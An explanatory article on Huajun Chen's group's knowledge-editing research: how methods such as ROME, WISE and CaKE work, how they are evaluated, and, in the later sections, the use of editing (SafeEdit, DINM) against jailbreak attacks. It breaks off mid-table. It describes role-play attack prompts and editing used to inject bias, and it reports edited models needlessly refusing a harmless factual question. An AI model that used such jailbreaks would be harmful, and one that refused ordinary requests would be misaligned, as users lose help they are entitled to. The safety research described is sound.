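# Huajun Chen's research on knowledge editing and its use for making language models safer

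## Who is Huajun Chen, and what is knowledge editing?

Huajun Chen (陈华钧) is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. He works on knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network, and on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. With his colleague Ningyu Zhang and various students, he has published a series of papers on knowledge editing, which means changing a trained model's answer on a chosen matter, with few examples and no full retraining, while leaving other answers alone. The group first worked on correcting outdated and mistaken facts. Later it applied the work to AI safety by trying the same methods on harmful answers.

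The group is called ZJUNLP. Its web page, whose latest news item is from June 2023, lists Chen as a full professor of computer science, director of a joint centre for "knowledge engine" research with Alibaba and Ant Group, and leading founder of OpenKG, which publishes Chinese knowledge graphs and the tools for building them. In January 2022 Zhejiang University and Alibaba released OpenBG, an open knowledge graph of business facts. In August 2024 OpenKG held a workshop on "large knowledge-enhanced models", and Chen and Zhang co-edited its papers for CEUR Workshop Proceedings (*Proceedings of the First International OpenKG Workshop*, 2024). A newer team profile, the university's *人工智能学院科研团队情况介绍表*, names Shumin Deng, a co-author of several editing papers, as head of ZJUNLP within the College of Artificial Intelligence. The profile still lists editing software among the group's main projects.

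### From graphs to language models

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United States, president, Joe Biden). The object of one fact can be the subject of the next, so a program can go from the country to its president and then to the president's wife. The graph is easy to correct because someone only has to replace one entry, and every query that uses that entry then returns the new result.

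In *Large Knowledge Model*, Chen (2023) compared knowledge graphs with language models. He is the only author of this position paper, and most of the other work is joint, so it is the best guide to his own views. A knowledge graph is accurate and readable, and people can trace its reasoning. But it is small, and the richer its format, the harder it is to fill. A language model covers far more ground because it learns from plain text, but it produces fluent falsehoods and its workings are hard for people to interpret. Chen cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT wrote knowledge graphs from memory. Roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the content was correct in common domains, and less than 20 per cent in obscure ones.

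He wants to combine the two in what he calls a Large Knowledge Model. It would learn from structured knowledge as well as from sequences of words, and it would store facts separately from the part that reasons, so that people could check and maintain them. Chen takes the idea of this separation from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper ends with five properties that such a model should have: augmented pretraining, authentic knowledge, accountable reasoning, abundant coverage and alignment with knowledge. Chen is proposing a research programme and reports no experiments on such a model.

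Editing plays a small part in the argument. People can query, change and delete entries in a knowledge graph, and Chen would like to do the same to the contents of a model. He warns that those contents are so interconnected that one change can have distant effects, and that undoing an edit does not always restore the earlier state. A graph could help by supplying the correct fact and showing which other facts depend on it. But he thinks it would be most effective, though hard, to use graphs during training, so that the model's knowledge has clearer boundaries before anyone edits it. If he is right, much of the difficulty of editing comes from how models learn, and better editing methods can remove only part of it.

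Chen discusses AI risk only briefly in the paper. He mentions false statements, harmful content and the need for models to match human values. He suggests "ethics knowledge bases" as a training target, but doesn't explain who would write them or how a moral principle would fit the format. He also discusses OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalization, which studies how weaker supervisors could guide more capable AI systems. He suggests using knowledge graphs, which are narrow but precise, as the supervisor. He does not discuss deliberate misuse or loss of control.

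### One edit and four tests

Suppose a model learned from text written during Donald Trump's first term, and someone in 2021 wants it to name Joe Biden as president of the United States. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) both use this example. After the edit, a researcher asks the model four kinds of questions.

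- The prompt used for the edit, "The president of the US is?". The share of edits for which the model now gives the new answer is the *reliability*.
- A rewording, such as "The leader of the United States is". Success here is *generalization*.
- A question whose answer follows from the new fact, such as who the First Lady is. The model should now name Jill Biden. This is *portability*.
- An unrelated question, such as the capital of France. *Locality* is the share of such answers that stay the same as before. A wrong answer counts as a success too, provided that it was wrong in the same way before the edit.

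*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally. Let f be the original model, f′ the edited one, x a question and y the new answer. Then f′(x) = y for every question within the scope of the edit, and f′(x) = f(x) for every question outside it. The question about the First Lady fits neither case, because its right answer has changed but is not "Joe Biden". Earlier tests mostly left out such questions, and Yao and colleagues introduced portability to cover them. The three types of portability question call the subject by another name, reverse the original question ("Of which country is Joe Biden president?"), or require one further step of reasoning, as the First Lady question does.

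### Where a model might keep a fact

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output, so it has no entry for the president that an editor could overwrite. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain two main parts. The attention part moves information between the words of the text. The feed-forward layer then processes the vector (a list of numbers) for each word separately, and many editing methods treat this layer as the model's store of facts.

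This view goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constants, a feed-forward layer computes g(x·K)·V. The first matrix, K, turns the incoming vector x into a longer one, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The function g weakens or removes the low numbers, and the second matrix, V, returns the result to the original length. This computation can also be read as a lookup, in which the layer measures how strongly x matches each "key" in K, then adds up the corresponding "values" in V, weighted by the strength of each match. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to some pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents the words likely to come next. In the simplest picture, a key that matches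 text about the American presidency has a value that raises the probability of "Trump", and an editor would change that value.

This picture is probably too simple. Zhang and colleagues cite critics who accept that these units follow interpretable patterns but deny that this amounts to storing a fact. In their own experiments, methods for locating a fact also tended to find the parts of the model related to the entity, the United States in this example, rather than the whole statement about its president.

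### Three families of methods

Zhang and colleagues group editing methods by analogy with human learning, in which a person meets a new idea, connects it with what they know, and masters it. The groups differ in what the editor changes.

Some methods supply outside knowledge and leave the model unchanged. IKE, for example, puts the new fact into the prompt with worked examples that show how to repeat the fact, apply it to related wordings, and leave other answers alone. SERAC keeps a list of edits and uses a classifier to check whether a question concerns one of them. If it does, a second, smaller model answers.

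Other methods merge the new knowledge into the computation by keeping the old weights and adding something that alters the activations, the temporary numbers a model computes while processing one input. GRACE keeps a codebook of stored cases. When an input comes close enough to one of them, GRACE replaces the activations at one layer with a learned substitute. T-Patcher adds one unit to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake it has to fix. The drawback of these methods is that the model may need more parts for every new fact.

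The last family changes the weights themselves. MEND trains a separate network to convert an ordinary training step into a small, targeted weight change. ROME finds where a fact is stored and rewrites it there. Zhang and colleagues see an advantage for this family when a model's weights are public, because a user can drop a prompt or a codebook, whereas an edit to the weights comes with the model. They go too far in saying that nobody can circumvent such a change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the mathematical form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer the editor changed, and even which relation.

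### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues, who are not part of Chen's group, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME is the standard example of a method that locates a fact in the model before editing it. For the presidency, it would work as follows.

1. *Locate.* The researchers run the model on "The president of the United States is" and save its activations. They run it again with noise added to the words "United States", so that the model loses the answer. Then they put back the saved activations one at a time and record how far the right answer recovers. This procedure, causal tracing, pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last word of the subject ("States").
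2. *Find the key.* At that word and in the chosen layer, ROME takes the vector k that enters the second matrix of the feed-forward layer. Here the whole vector is the key, whereas Geva and colleagues used the term for the separate patterns in the first matrix.
3. *Find the new value.* ROME searches, by repeated small adjustments, for an output vector v that makes the model answer "Joe Biden" when it replaces the layer's normal output.
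4. *Write it in.* ROME replaces the second matrix W with W′ = W + a·bᵀ, a "rank-one" change because two vectors define all of it. It sets b = C⁻¹k and a = (v − Wk)/(bᵀk). Multiplying out gives W′k = v, so the old key now produces the new value.

The matrix C in the last step summarises the keys in a large body of ordinary text. Using its inverse steers the edit away from directions that other keys commonly use, so their outputs change as little as possible. This calculation is not specific to transformers, because any matrix can act as a memory that maps keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same steps to Mamba, a different architecture.

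Researchers disagree about how much the first step contributes. Meng and colleagues tried the edit at many layers and words, and it worked best at the last word of the subject and in the middle layers, as the tracing had suggested. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared individual facts and found almost no relation between where tracing located a fact and where editing it succeeded. ROME does not trace each fact before editing it. It uses the same layer for all facts, chosen from averages, which by default is layer 6 in the model GPT-J. Its good results therefore show that a middle layer is a workable place to write a new fact, but do not establish whether the old one was stored there.

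### Comparing the methods

By 2023 there were many editing methods, but their inventors had tested them on different models and under different conditions. Yao and colleagues tested nine of them under uniform conditions, along with ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of a single layer. Their main models were T5-XL, with 3 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The questions came from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, and CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts that should be hard to edit into a model. The table gives percentages for GPT-J. The first three score columns are for CounterFact, and the last is from a separate portability test.

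| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability (one further step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.9 | 97.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| IKE | 99.6 | 72.7 | 35.6 | 55.4 |
| SERAC | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 5.5 |
| T-Patcher | 100.0 | 84.0 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| MEND | 73.8 | 74.2 | 93.8 | 11.3 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 | 50.9 |

Fine-tuning scored very well on reliability but changed nearly every unrelated answer in the test. SERAC had the best overall results on the usual three measures, but it almost always failed to draw a consequence from the new fact. IKE and ROME succeeded at this about half the time.

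ROME's reliability also varied between larger models. On ZsRE, it reached 99 per cent with GPT-NeoX-20B but only 22 per cent with OPT-13B. Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to a matrix that ROME has to invert, which in OPT-13B has no inverse. They also tested sequential editing, which makes many edits to the same model without resetting it. ROME still worked after 10 edits but had deteriorated by 100, while SERAC and T-Patcher, which don't change the original weights, stayed fairly stable. They concluded that the methods could already change single facts well, but that weak portability, side effects, and demands on time and memory limited their practical use.

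The group needed common software for the comparison and released it as EasyEdit. Until then, each method had its own code and input format. In EasyEdit, a user chooses a method and a model and supplies a prompt and the new answer. The same function runs every method and returns the edited model. A setting determines whether the next edit starts from the original weights or builds on the last edit. Wang and colleagues also set common measures: the four above, the fluency of the model's writing (which falls when it begins to repeat itself), and the time and memory used. MEND took about 6 seconds to make ten edits to a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, not counting the time to train its extra network, and ROME took about 188 seconds.

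In their tests on Llama 2, GRACE scored 99 per cent on the original prompts but under 1 per cent on rewordings, which shows why tests should include rewordings. Bugs in shared code can affect every study that uses it. Zhang and colleagues had to revise their scores on KnowEdit, the benchmark in their 2024 study, after fixing bugs in EasyEdit's versions of ROME and of MEMIT, a relative of ROME that writes many facts at once. Wang and colleagues also warn that someone could use such a tool to edit toxic or biased answers into a model. The group keeps a public list of papers on editing and has prepared conference tutorials, though it cancelled the one for AAAI 2024 because some speakers could not attend in person.

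The group has also tried editing more than single facts in text. One project corrected and added facts in knowledge-graph embeddings, the vectors a program learns for a graph's entries. InstructEdit trained one editor for several kinds of task, using a written instruction to indicate which kind. The group also edited the answers that multimodal models, which take images as well as text, give to questions about pictures, and found this harder than editing text alone. Another study changed a model's definition of a category and checked how this affected the category's members. The new definition often took hold, but it could distort what the model said about particular examples. Another project tried to shift the personality a model displays when it gives opinions, for instance towards extraversion or neuroticism. OneEdit returns to knowledge graphs, where Chen started. A user states a correction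 in ordinary language, and the system updates a knowledge graph and a language model together, using the graph to catch conflicts between the new fact and earlier edits.

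## How reliably can editing change what a model knows?

Editing can change a model's answer to a single question quite reliably. It is much worse at changing the conclusions that follow from that answer, and most methods break down after many edits. In 2025, researchers outside Chen's group found that much of the apparent success on single questions came from how people tested it.

### A larger benchmark

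In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues combined six datasets into a benchmark called KnowEdit and used it to test eight editing methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model with 7 billion weights. Two of the datasets draw on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. One contains facts added after July 2022, and the other contains counterfactual statements. ZsRE is the question-answering set from the 2023 comparison. The WikiBio edits replace invented statements in biographies that GPT-3 wrote. The ConvSent edits change the model's opinions, such as whether it speaks well or badly of bananas, and the Sanitation edits erase private information.

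ROME's corrected scores on the recent Wikidata facts were 97.18 per cent for edit success (here reliability and generalization combined), 55.25 per cent for portability and 54.77 per cent for locality. Nearly all the edits worked, but the model answered only about half of the related questions correctly, and almost half of the answers that should have stayed the same changed. ROME's locality had been above 90 per cent in the 2023 comparison. The newer test is probably harder because it includes other facts about the same subject, which a change to the subject's key can easily disturb.

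Fine-tuning worked better than its reputation suggests. A common version, FT-L, trains one feed-forward layer and reached only 55.75 per cent edit success on the same facts. Its training objective is flawed because it uses the prediction at a single position to raise the probability of every word in the new answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried FT-M, which trains the same layer in the usual way, word by word, and reached 100 per cent, with higher portability and locality than ROME. Some of the advantage of specialised methods in earlier studies may therefore have come from a weak baseline. None of the methods changed opinions well, and the best score was 62.75 per cent.

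The researchers also checked whether editing damages a model's general abilities and found little change, but this is weak evidence because they made only five edits before the check. One test was MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. The unedited model scored 6.87 per cent, while random guessing would give about 25, so something was wrong with the set-up and this test could hardly have shown any damage. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score did fall, from 45.39 to 34.60 after five FT-L edits.

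Zhang and colleagues then made up to 1,000 edits in sequence, mixing questions from three of the datasets. They tested FT-L, ROME and AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small extra matrices. The performance of all three had dropped sharply by 1,000 edits, though AdaLoRA stayed fairly stable up to about 100. One likely reason is that a method such as ROME keeps rewriting the same layer. Another is that these methods rely on calculations from the original model, which earlier edits have changed.

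### Conflict and distortion

Edits can also interfere with each other or with knowledge they weren't meant to change. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied both problems in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

Li and colleagues call the first problem *knowledge conflict*. Suppose someone changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and later changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The later edit should cancel the earlier one, but the model may still complete "Jacques is the husband of" with "Marie". ROME is especially prone to this because it attaches each edit to its subject, one to Marie and the other to Jacques, so the old statement survives. Li and colleagues measured how often the latest fact became more probable than the one it should replace. For single edits, ROME achieved this in at least 99.9 per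 cent of cases. For reversed pairs like this one, it scored 0 per cent with both models on the "implicit" version of the measure, and no other method scored much above 15 per cent.

Editing two facts can also weaken a model's knowledge of a third fact that links them. In one example, the researchers change the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and then change the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. Neither edit changes the fact that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's. After edits with ROME, the probability that GPT-J assigned to such linking facts fell by 81 per cent.

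*Knowledge distortion* is damage to the other right answers to a question. "Where was Joe Biden born?" has several, including Scranton and America. Li and colleagues replaced one right answer with a wrong one, then used a second edit to put it back. This should have restored the model to its original state, but it became less likely to give the other right answers. With ROME on GPT-J, 67 per cent of those answers lost probability, and 79 per cent did when the temporary wrong answer was unrelated in meaning to the right ones. This measure counts even a tiny loss, so it shows how widespread the distortion was, not how severe.

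Li and colleagues could prevent most of this by giving the editor three right answers at once. With MEMIT on GPT-J, the share of right answers that lost probability fell from 57 to 2.5 per cent in the easier setting, and from 72 to 4 per cent in the harder one. However, the success rate of the edits also fell, from nearly 100 per cent to 94 and 80 per cent respectively. The method also requires knowing the other right answers beforehand, which the researchers took from a knowledge graph.

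They describe the damage as irreversible. Another edit cannot undo it, but a user who has kept a copy of the original weights can restore them. To deal with conflicts, they suggested checking new facts against logical rules. The system in *OneEdit* (2024) does this by searching its graph for an entry with the same subject and relation before each edit, and it also handles reversed facts. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an independent survey with its own tests, also describes distortion and a loss of general abilities after editing.

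### How a fact travels through the model

Research on circuits offers one explanation for why a model can state a new fact but not reason with it. A circuit is the set of connected parts that a model uses for a particular task. ROME treats a fact as stored in one place, whereas *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces how several parts produce it together.

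The researchers treated the model as a network of feed-forward layers and attention heads, the parallel units inside each attention layer. They switched off one connection at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. If it hardly fell, they removed that connection, and the connections left at the end formed the circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than 10 per cent of the network kept over 70 per cent of its performance on the facts used to build them. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. The test was lenient, since the right answer only had to be among the ten most probable next words.

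One of their examples is the prompt "The official language of France is". A head in layer 14 attends to the word "language" and outputs related words. Another head in that layer carries information from "France" to the end of the prompt, and its output already includes "French". The feed-forward part of layer 17 combines these signals, which makes "French" the most probable next word, and later heads raise its probability further.

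The researchers then compared circuits before and after an edit. In one case, they used ROME to change the model's answer to "Intel". Before the edit, a head in layer 15 copied the word "controller" from the prompt. Afterwards, the same head copied "Intel" from the subject, where ROME had written it. This suggests that the edit may add a strong signal that the rest of the circuit picks up, without changing how the model stored the old fact. The signal can also spread too far, since the edited model gave "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server too.

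The same thing happens with questions that need a further step. The researchers changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China and asked for the official currency of his home country. The unedited model had answered this kind of question correctly, but the edited one answered "China". A head that had extracted the final answer before the edit now extracted the new country.

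### Training a model to use the new fact

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, looked more closely at how models answer such questions. Their main example is the prompt "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". In their account, the early layers find the country, the middle layers pass it to the end of the prompt along with the idea of a capital, and the later layers find the city.

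They tested this by swapping the activations at the end of the prompt. For example, in a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced France with China and expected the answer "Renminbi". Swaps like this worked 85 per cent of the time with Llama 3 8B and 97 per cent with Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the relation, such as "currency" with "capital", worked only about 55 per cent of the time, so the evidence for that part of the account is weaker.

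If the account is right, an edit to one layer can come too early or too late. ROME edits an early layer, and the edit takes effect when its subject is present there. Suppose the edit gives the United Kingdom a new capital. In a question about a British person, "United Kingdom" may appear in the activations only after that layer, so the model still uses the old capital. A late-layer edit to the person's citizenship can also fail, because the model may have already worked out the old country before it reaches the edit. In the experiments, as predicted, ROME did worse when the edited fact belonged to the later step, and WISE, which edits a late layer, did worse when it belonged to the earlier one.

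CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) therefore trains all the layers, using exercises that require the new fact at different points in the computation. Suppose the edit should make a person a citizen of Japan. Some of the training text states this plainly. One puzzle describes three people wearing different colours, with this person in green, and asks for the citizenship of the one in green, so the model has to retrieve the new fact late in the computation. Another says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asks for the page with the person's country, so the model has to retrieve Japan and use it for a further step. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so they don't give away answers to the test questions.

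The main test was MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four steps. On its main set, Llama 3 8B answered 57.3 per cent correctly after CaKE edits and 17.6 per cent after ROME edits, although it got 86.8 per cent of the separate steps right with ROME. The next best method was LoRA, which fine-tunes the model on the bare facts using small extra matrices. It scored 27.6 per cent. Scores on general tests stayed close to those of the unedited model. CaKE's lead over LoRA was smaller on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, where CaKE scored 65.4 per cent and LoRA 53.2 per cent.

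The comparison with LoRA shows that the exercises help, but not that they help for the reason given, because other reasoning exercises might have worked as well. The tests also required the model to answer directly, without writing out its reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning can state the country first and then the capital, which makes each step an easier question. The researchers leave that case to future work.

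Ordinary training also seems to spread a fact over several layers. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. They found that the middle and deeper layers first learned to extract the facts, and the lower layers enriched their representations later. The models also learned new facts more easily when these were related to something they had already learned.

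### A separate memory for edits

*WISE* addresses a different problem, which is that editing breaks down after many edits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report that earlier methods could not combine reliability, generalization and locality in that setting. Methods that rewrite the weights damage other knowledge, while GRACE, which looks up stored cases, fails on rewordings. WISE keeps the original weights and adds a second set for the edits.

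1. *Copy a matrix.* WISE copies the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, in the middle-to-late part of the model. The original, W, is the main memory, and the copy, W′, is the side memory.
2. *Divide the edits.* It splits the edits into groups and gives each group its own copy of the side memory. In each copy, training can change only a random selection of the weights, for example 20 per cent, so different groups mostly change different weights.
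3. *Merge the copies.* WISE combines them into one side memory. It discards the smallest changes, and where copies would push a weight in opposite directions, it chooses one direction and averages the changes that agree with it.
4. *Route each question.* For a question x, the router calculates ‖a(x)·(W′ − W)‖, where a(x) is the vector that enters the matrix. This is the size of the difference that the side memory would make. Training pushes the number up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones. If it exceeds the lowest value recorded for any edit, the model uses the side memory, and otherwise it uses the main one.

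After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B on ZsRE, WISE scored 77 per cent for reliability, 72 for generalization and 100 for locality. GRACE scored 93, 8 and 100 on the same measures, while ROME scored 1 per cent or less on all three. After 3,000 edits, WISE's average across the three measures was 71 per cent. A version that kept several side memories and chose between them averaged 73 per cent. It would have averaged 82 if it had always chosen the right memory, so choosing correctly was by then a large part of the difficulty. The basic version of WISE increases the number of weights by 0.64 per cent and slows the model by about 3 per cent.

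### What happens under a stricter test

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that these methods were much less successful when tested in conditions closer to normal use. Its benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three well-known question-answering datasets, and the researchers edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. For single edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, the six methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent under the usual kind of test. Scores on ZsRE also fell, from an average of 95.6 to 43.8 per cent across three models, so the choice of questions was not the main cause.

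Two features of the older tests had inflated the scores most. One is *teacher forcing*, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words while the model predicts each next one. For example, QAEdit includes the question of whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the target answer is "Horacio Coppola". Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, but this example treats each name as one token. If the edited model started with "Walter" in normal use, it would continue from there and the whole answer would be wrong. With teacher forcing, the tester replaces "Walter" with "Horacio" before the model predicts the next token, which makes "Coppola" easy to guess. Because the older tests counted matching tokens, the model gets half marks for an answer it would never have given.

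The other is *length truncation*, in which the tester cuts the model's answer to the length of the target. Suppose the model starts correctly but doesn't stop, and writes "Horacio Coppola Horacio Coppola" or adds a false claim about the marriage. Only "Horacio Coppola" is left after the cut, so the answer gets a perfect score, even though a user would see the rest.

Yang and colleagues changed these features one at a time on Llama 3 8B. With a bare question as the prompt, removing teacher forcing lowered WISE's score from 90.8 to 76.5 per cent. Truncation had a much larger effect. When the researchers let the model stop by itself and had another model judge the answers, WISE fell from 70.0 to 4.6 per cent and ROME from 95.4 to 47.8. Small changes to the prompt also mattered. Under the older scoring, adding a simple instruction to answer the question cut GRACE's score from 99.8 to 41.2.

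The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-2-7B-chat on QAEdit. The last column is for 1,000 edits in a row.

| Method | Older test, one edit | Stricter test, one edit | Stricter test, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

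WISE's fall from 99.8 to 21.6 per cent came mainly from errors that the model added after a correct answer. The judge had instructions to reject answers that contradicted the target or repeated it, so the model did produce the new fact in some of the answers counted as failures. The stricter test measures how often a user gets a usable answer, but it probably understates how often the edit changed what the model knows.

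After 1,000 edits, the average success rate across methods and models was about 10 per cent. Models edited with FT-M still gave many of the new answers, but Llama-2 kept only 7 per cent of its unrelated answers. In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, the researchers made 100 edits in five batches and retested the earlier batches each time. Later edits quickly undid earlier ones, and new edits became less effective.

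It is unclear how much of this applies to KnowEdit. Zhang and colleagues write that the model generated its answers itself, which would rule out teacher forcing. But they take their accuracy measure from the group's 2023 comparison, which Yang and colleagues describe as teacher-forced. The high edit-success scores therefore need more caution than the poor results for portability and long series of edits, because teacher forcing is the more generous test and would have made those results look better, not worse.

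The critique covers only six methods, tested on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It leaves out prompt-based methods such as IKE and newer ones such as AlphaEdit, which tries to protect existing knowledge during each weight change. The group accepted the point about testing and added the stricter evaluation to EasyEdit in March 2025.

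## Can editing stop a model from giving harmful answers?

Editing with a single example can make a small model refuse most of the attacks in the group's own test. But much of that effect comes from an instruction added to every question, and the edited models often repeat themselves or refuse harmless requests. When other researchers repeated the tests, the results varied widely between models.

### The case for editing

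Developers usually make a model safer by training it further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of good answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. A model trained this way will refuse a plain question such as "Where can I sell stolen art pieces?", but it may still answer if someone puts the question inside an attack prompt, such as a role-play story designed to get round the refusal.

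One possible reason is that the training leaves harmful tendencies in the weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 before and after DPO. The model wrote less toxic text afterwards, but its weights, including the vectors in the feed-forward layers that promote toxic words, had barely changed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, proposed editing the harmful part of the weights instead. Ningyu Zhang and Chen are the corresponding authors. The group uses "detoxification" for any change that makes a model refuse or answer safely when someone asks for harmful content. They hoped that an edit would be permanent and would need little computation and only one example. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) recommends editing for new risks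 that need fixing before the next round of safety training, but warns that too many edits can damage the model. People can also use editing to insert falsehoods or bias into a model, as Canyu Chen, Baixiang Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* and *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025) warns.

Some members of the group, without Chen, had already tried editing on SafeGen, a dataset of unsafe answers. In *Safety Analysis of Large Model Content Generation Based on Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that editing could correct many kinds of unsafe behaviour, but that the edited models wrote less fluently than the researchers had hoped. The later work had the same problem.

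### The SafeEdit benchmark

To test detoxification, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit. It covers nine categories of harm: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each, 540 in all. The researchers collected 48 attack prompts from websites and papers and wrote some themselves. Most (38) are requests to pretend, for example by playing a character. Any of the questions can be inserted into any of the prompts. The test set combines ten questions from each category with 15 attack prompts to make 1,350 cases. Each case also includes a safe answer by GPT-4 and a usually unsafe answer by an older OpenAI model.

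Suppose an edit uses the question about stolen art inside a role-play story. *Defence success* is the share of cases in which the edited model now responds safely to the input used for the edit. *Defence generalization* measures the same thing for four other inputs:

- the harmful question alone
- the same question with another attack prompt
- another harmful question with the same attack prompt
- another question with another attack prompt.

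The researchers edit the original model afresh for each case and test the result. A classifier labels each answer safe or unsafe. They trained it on half of a set of 1,800 answers labelled by people. On the answers set aside for testing, it was about 97 per cent accurate, compared with 86 per cent for the existing classifier they started from. It checks only for safety, so a nonsensical answer can pass.

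### How DINM works

Methods such as ROME attach an edit to the subject of a sentence. An attack prompt may be several sentences long and have no clear subject, so the group designed another method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), named after the monitoring of a patient's nerves during surgery.

1. *Choose a layer.* DINM runs the model on the safe and the unsafe response and compares the vectors h that come out of each layer ℓ. It chooses the layer where they differ most, ℓ* = argmax ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖, and calls this the toxic layer.
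2. *Train towards the safe answer.* Only the second matrix of that layer's feed-forward part can change. For an attack X and a safe answer Y, the loss is L_e = −log P′(Y | X, S), where P′ is the probability under the edited model. S is an instruction that DINM adds to the end of every query. It begins: "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer."
3. *Protect ordinary answers.* DINM also takes one harmless question q and adds a penalty, L_c = KL(P′(· | q, S) ‖ P(· | q, S)). KL divergence measures how far the edited model's predictions have moved from those of the original, P.
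4. *Combine the two.* The total loss is L = c·L_e + L_c, with c = 0.1. Ten training steps complete the edit.

With Llama-2-7B-Chat, DINM selected the 29th of 32 layers in 1,147 of the 1,350 cases, the 30th in 182 and the last in 21. With Mistral-7B, it selected the last layer every time. These results are only weak evidence that harmful tendencies are stored in the late layers, because each layer adds its output to what it receives. Differences between two texts can therefore build up and be largest near the end, wherever they began.

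### The 2024 results

The table compares DINM with two older editing methods, FT-L and MEND. Generalization is the average over the four kinds of input, and the last column gives the score on TriviaQA, the quiz questions used in the group's earlier tests. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | Defence success | Defence generalization | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 44.44 | 43.51 | 55.15 |
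| | FT-L | 97.70 | 74.04 | 55.71 |
| | MEND | 92.88 | 62.47 | 55.27 |
| | DINM | 96.02 | 86.74 | 53.37 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.33 | 47.30 | 51.24 |
| | FT-L | 69.85 | 57.38 | 56.34 |
| | MEND | 88.74 | 66.12 | 54.78 |
| | DINM | 95.41 | 96.84 | 47.53 |

DINM generalized far better than the other methods. An edit based on one category of harm also worked on the others, with success rates above 70 per cent for Llama-2 and 95 per cent for Mistral. Question answering appeared to get only slightly worse, but the researchers measured this after a single edit, the one about stolen art. Summaries of news articles also got worse. Some of the drop in question answering came from needless refusals. When someone asked which city the International Criminal Court is in, the edited models usually apologised and said they had no opinions.

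The researchers used a separate test set to compare DINM with SFT and DPO. The safety score averages results on harmful questions alone and on new questions with new attacks. On Mistral, DINM scored 97.12 per cent, DPO 93.70 and SFT 87.53. The gap was much larger in question answering, where DINM kept a score of 42.88 while SFT fell to 10.25 and DPO to 6.12. However, the training data for SFT and DPO consisted of attacks, with no ordinary questions, so it did little to train the models to do anything but refuse. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about safety training that also includes ordinary questions.

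On Llama-2, the main table gives DINM a safety score of 92.20, compared with 84.20 for DPO and 81.30 for SFT. DINM's score should be the average of three edits, but the appendix lists their scores as 84.32, 87.53 and 92.84, which average 88.23. That is still higher than the other two methods, though DINM's worst edit scored about the same as DPO. The three methods scored similarly on question answering, with 51.62 for DINM, 50.14 for DPO and 54.63 for SFT.

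### How much the edit contributes

DINM consists of an edit and an added instruction, and Wang and colleagues also tested each alone. The table shows how often the model responded safely to new harmful questions.

| | Llama-2, same attack | Llama-2, new attack | Mistral, same attack | Mistral, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.59 | 21.15 | 43.26 | 48.70 |
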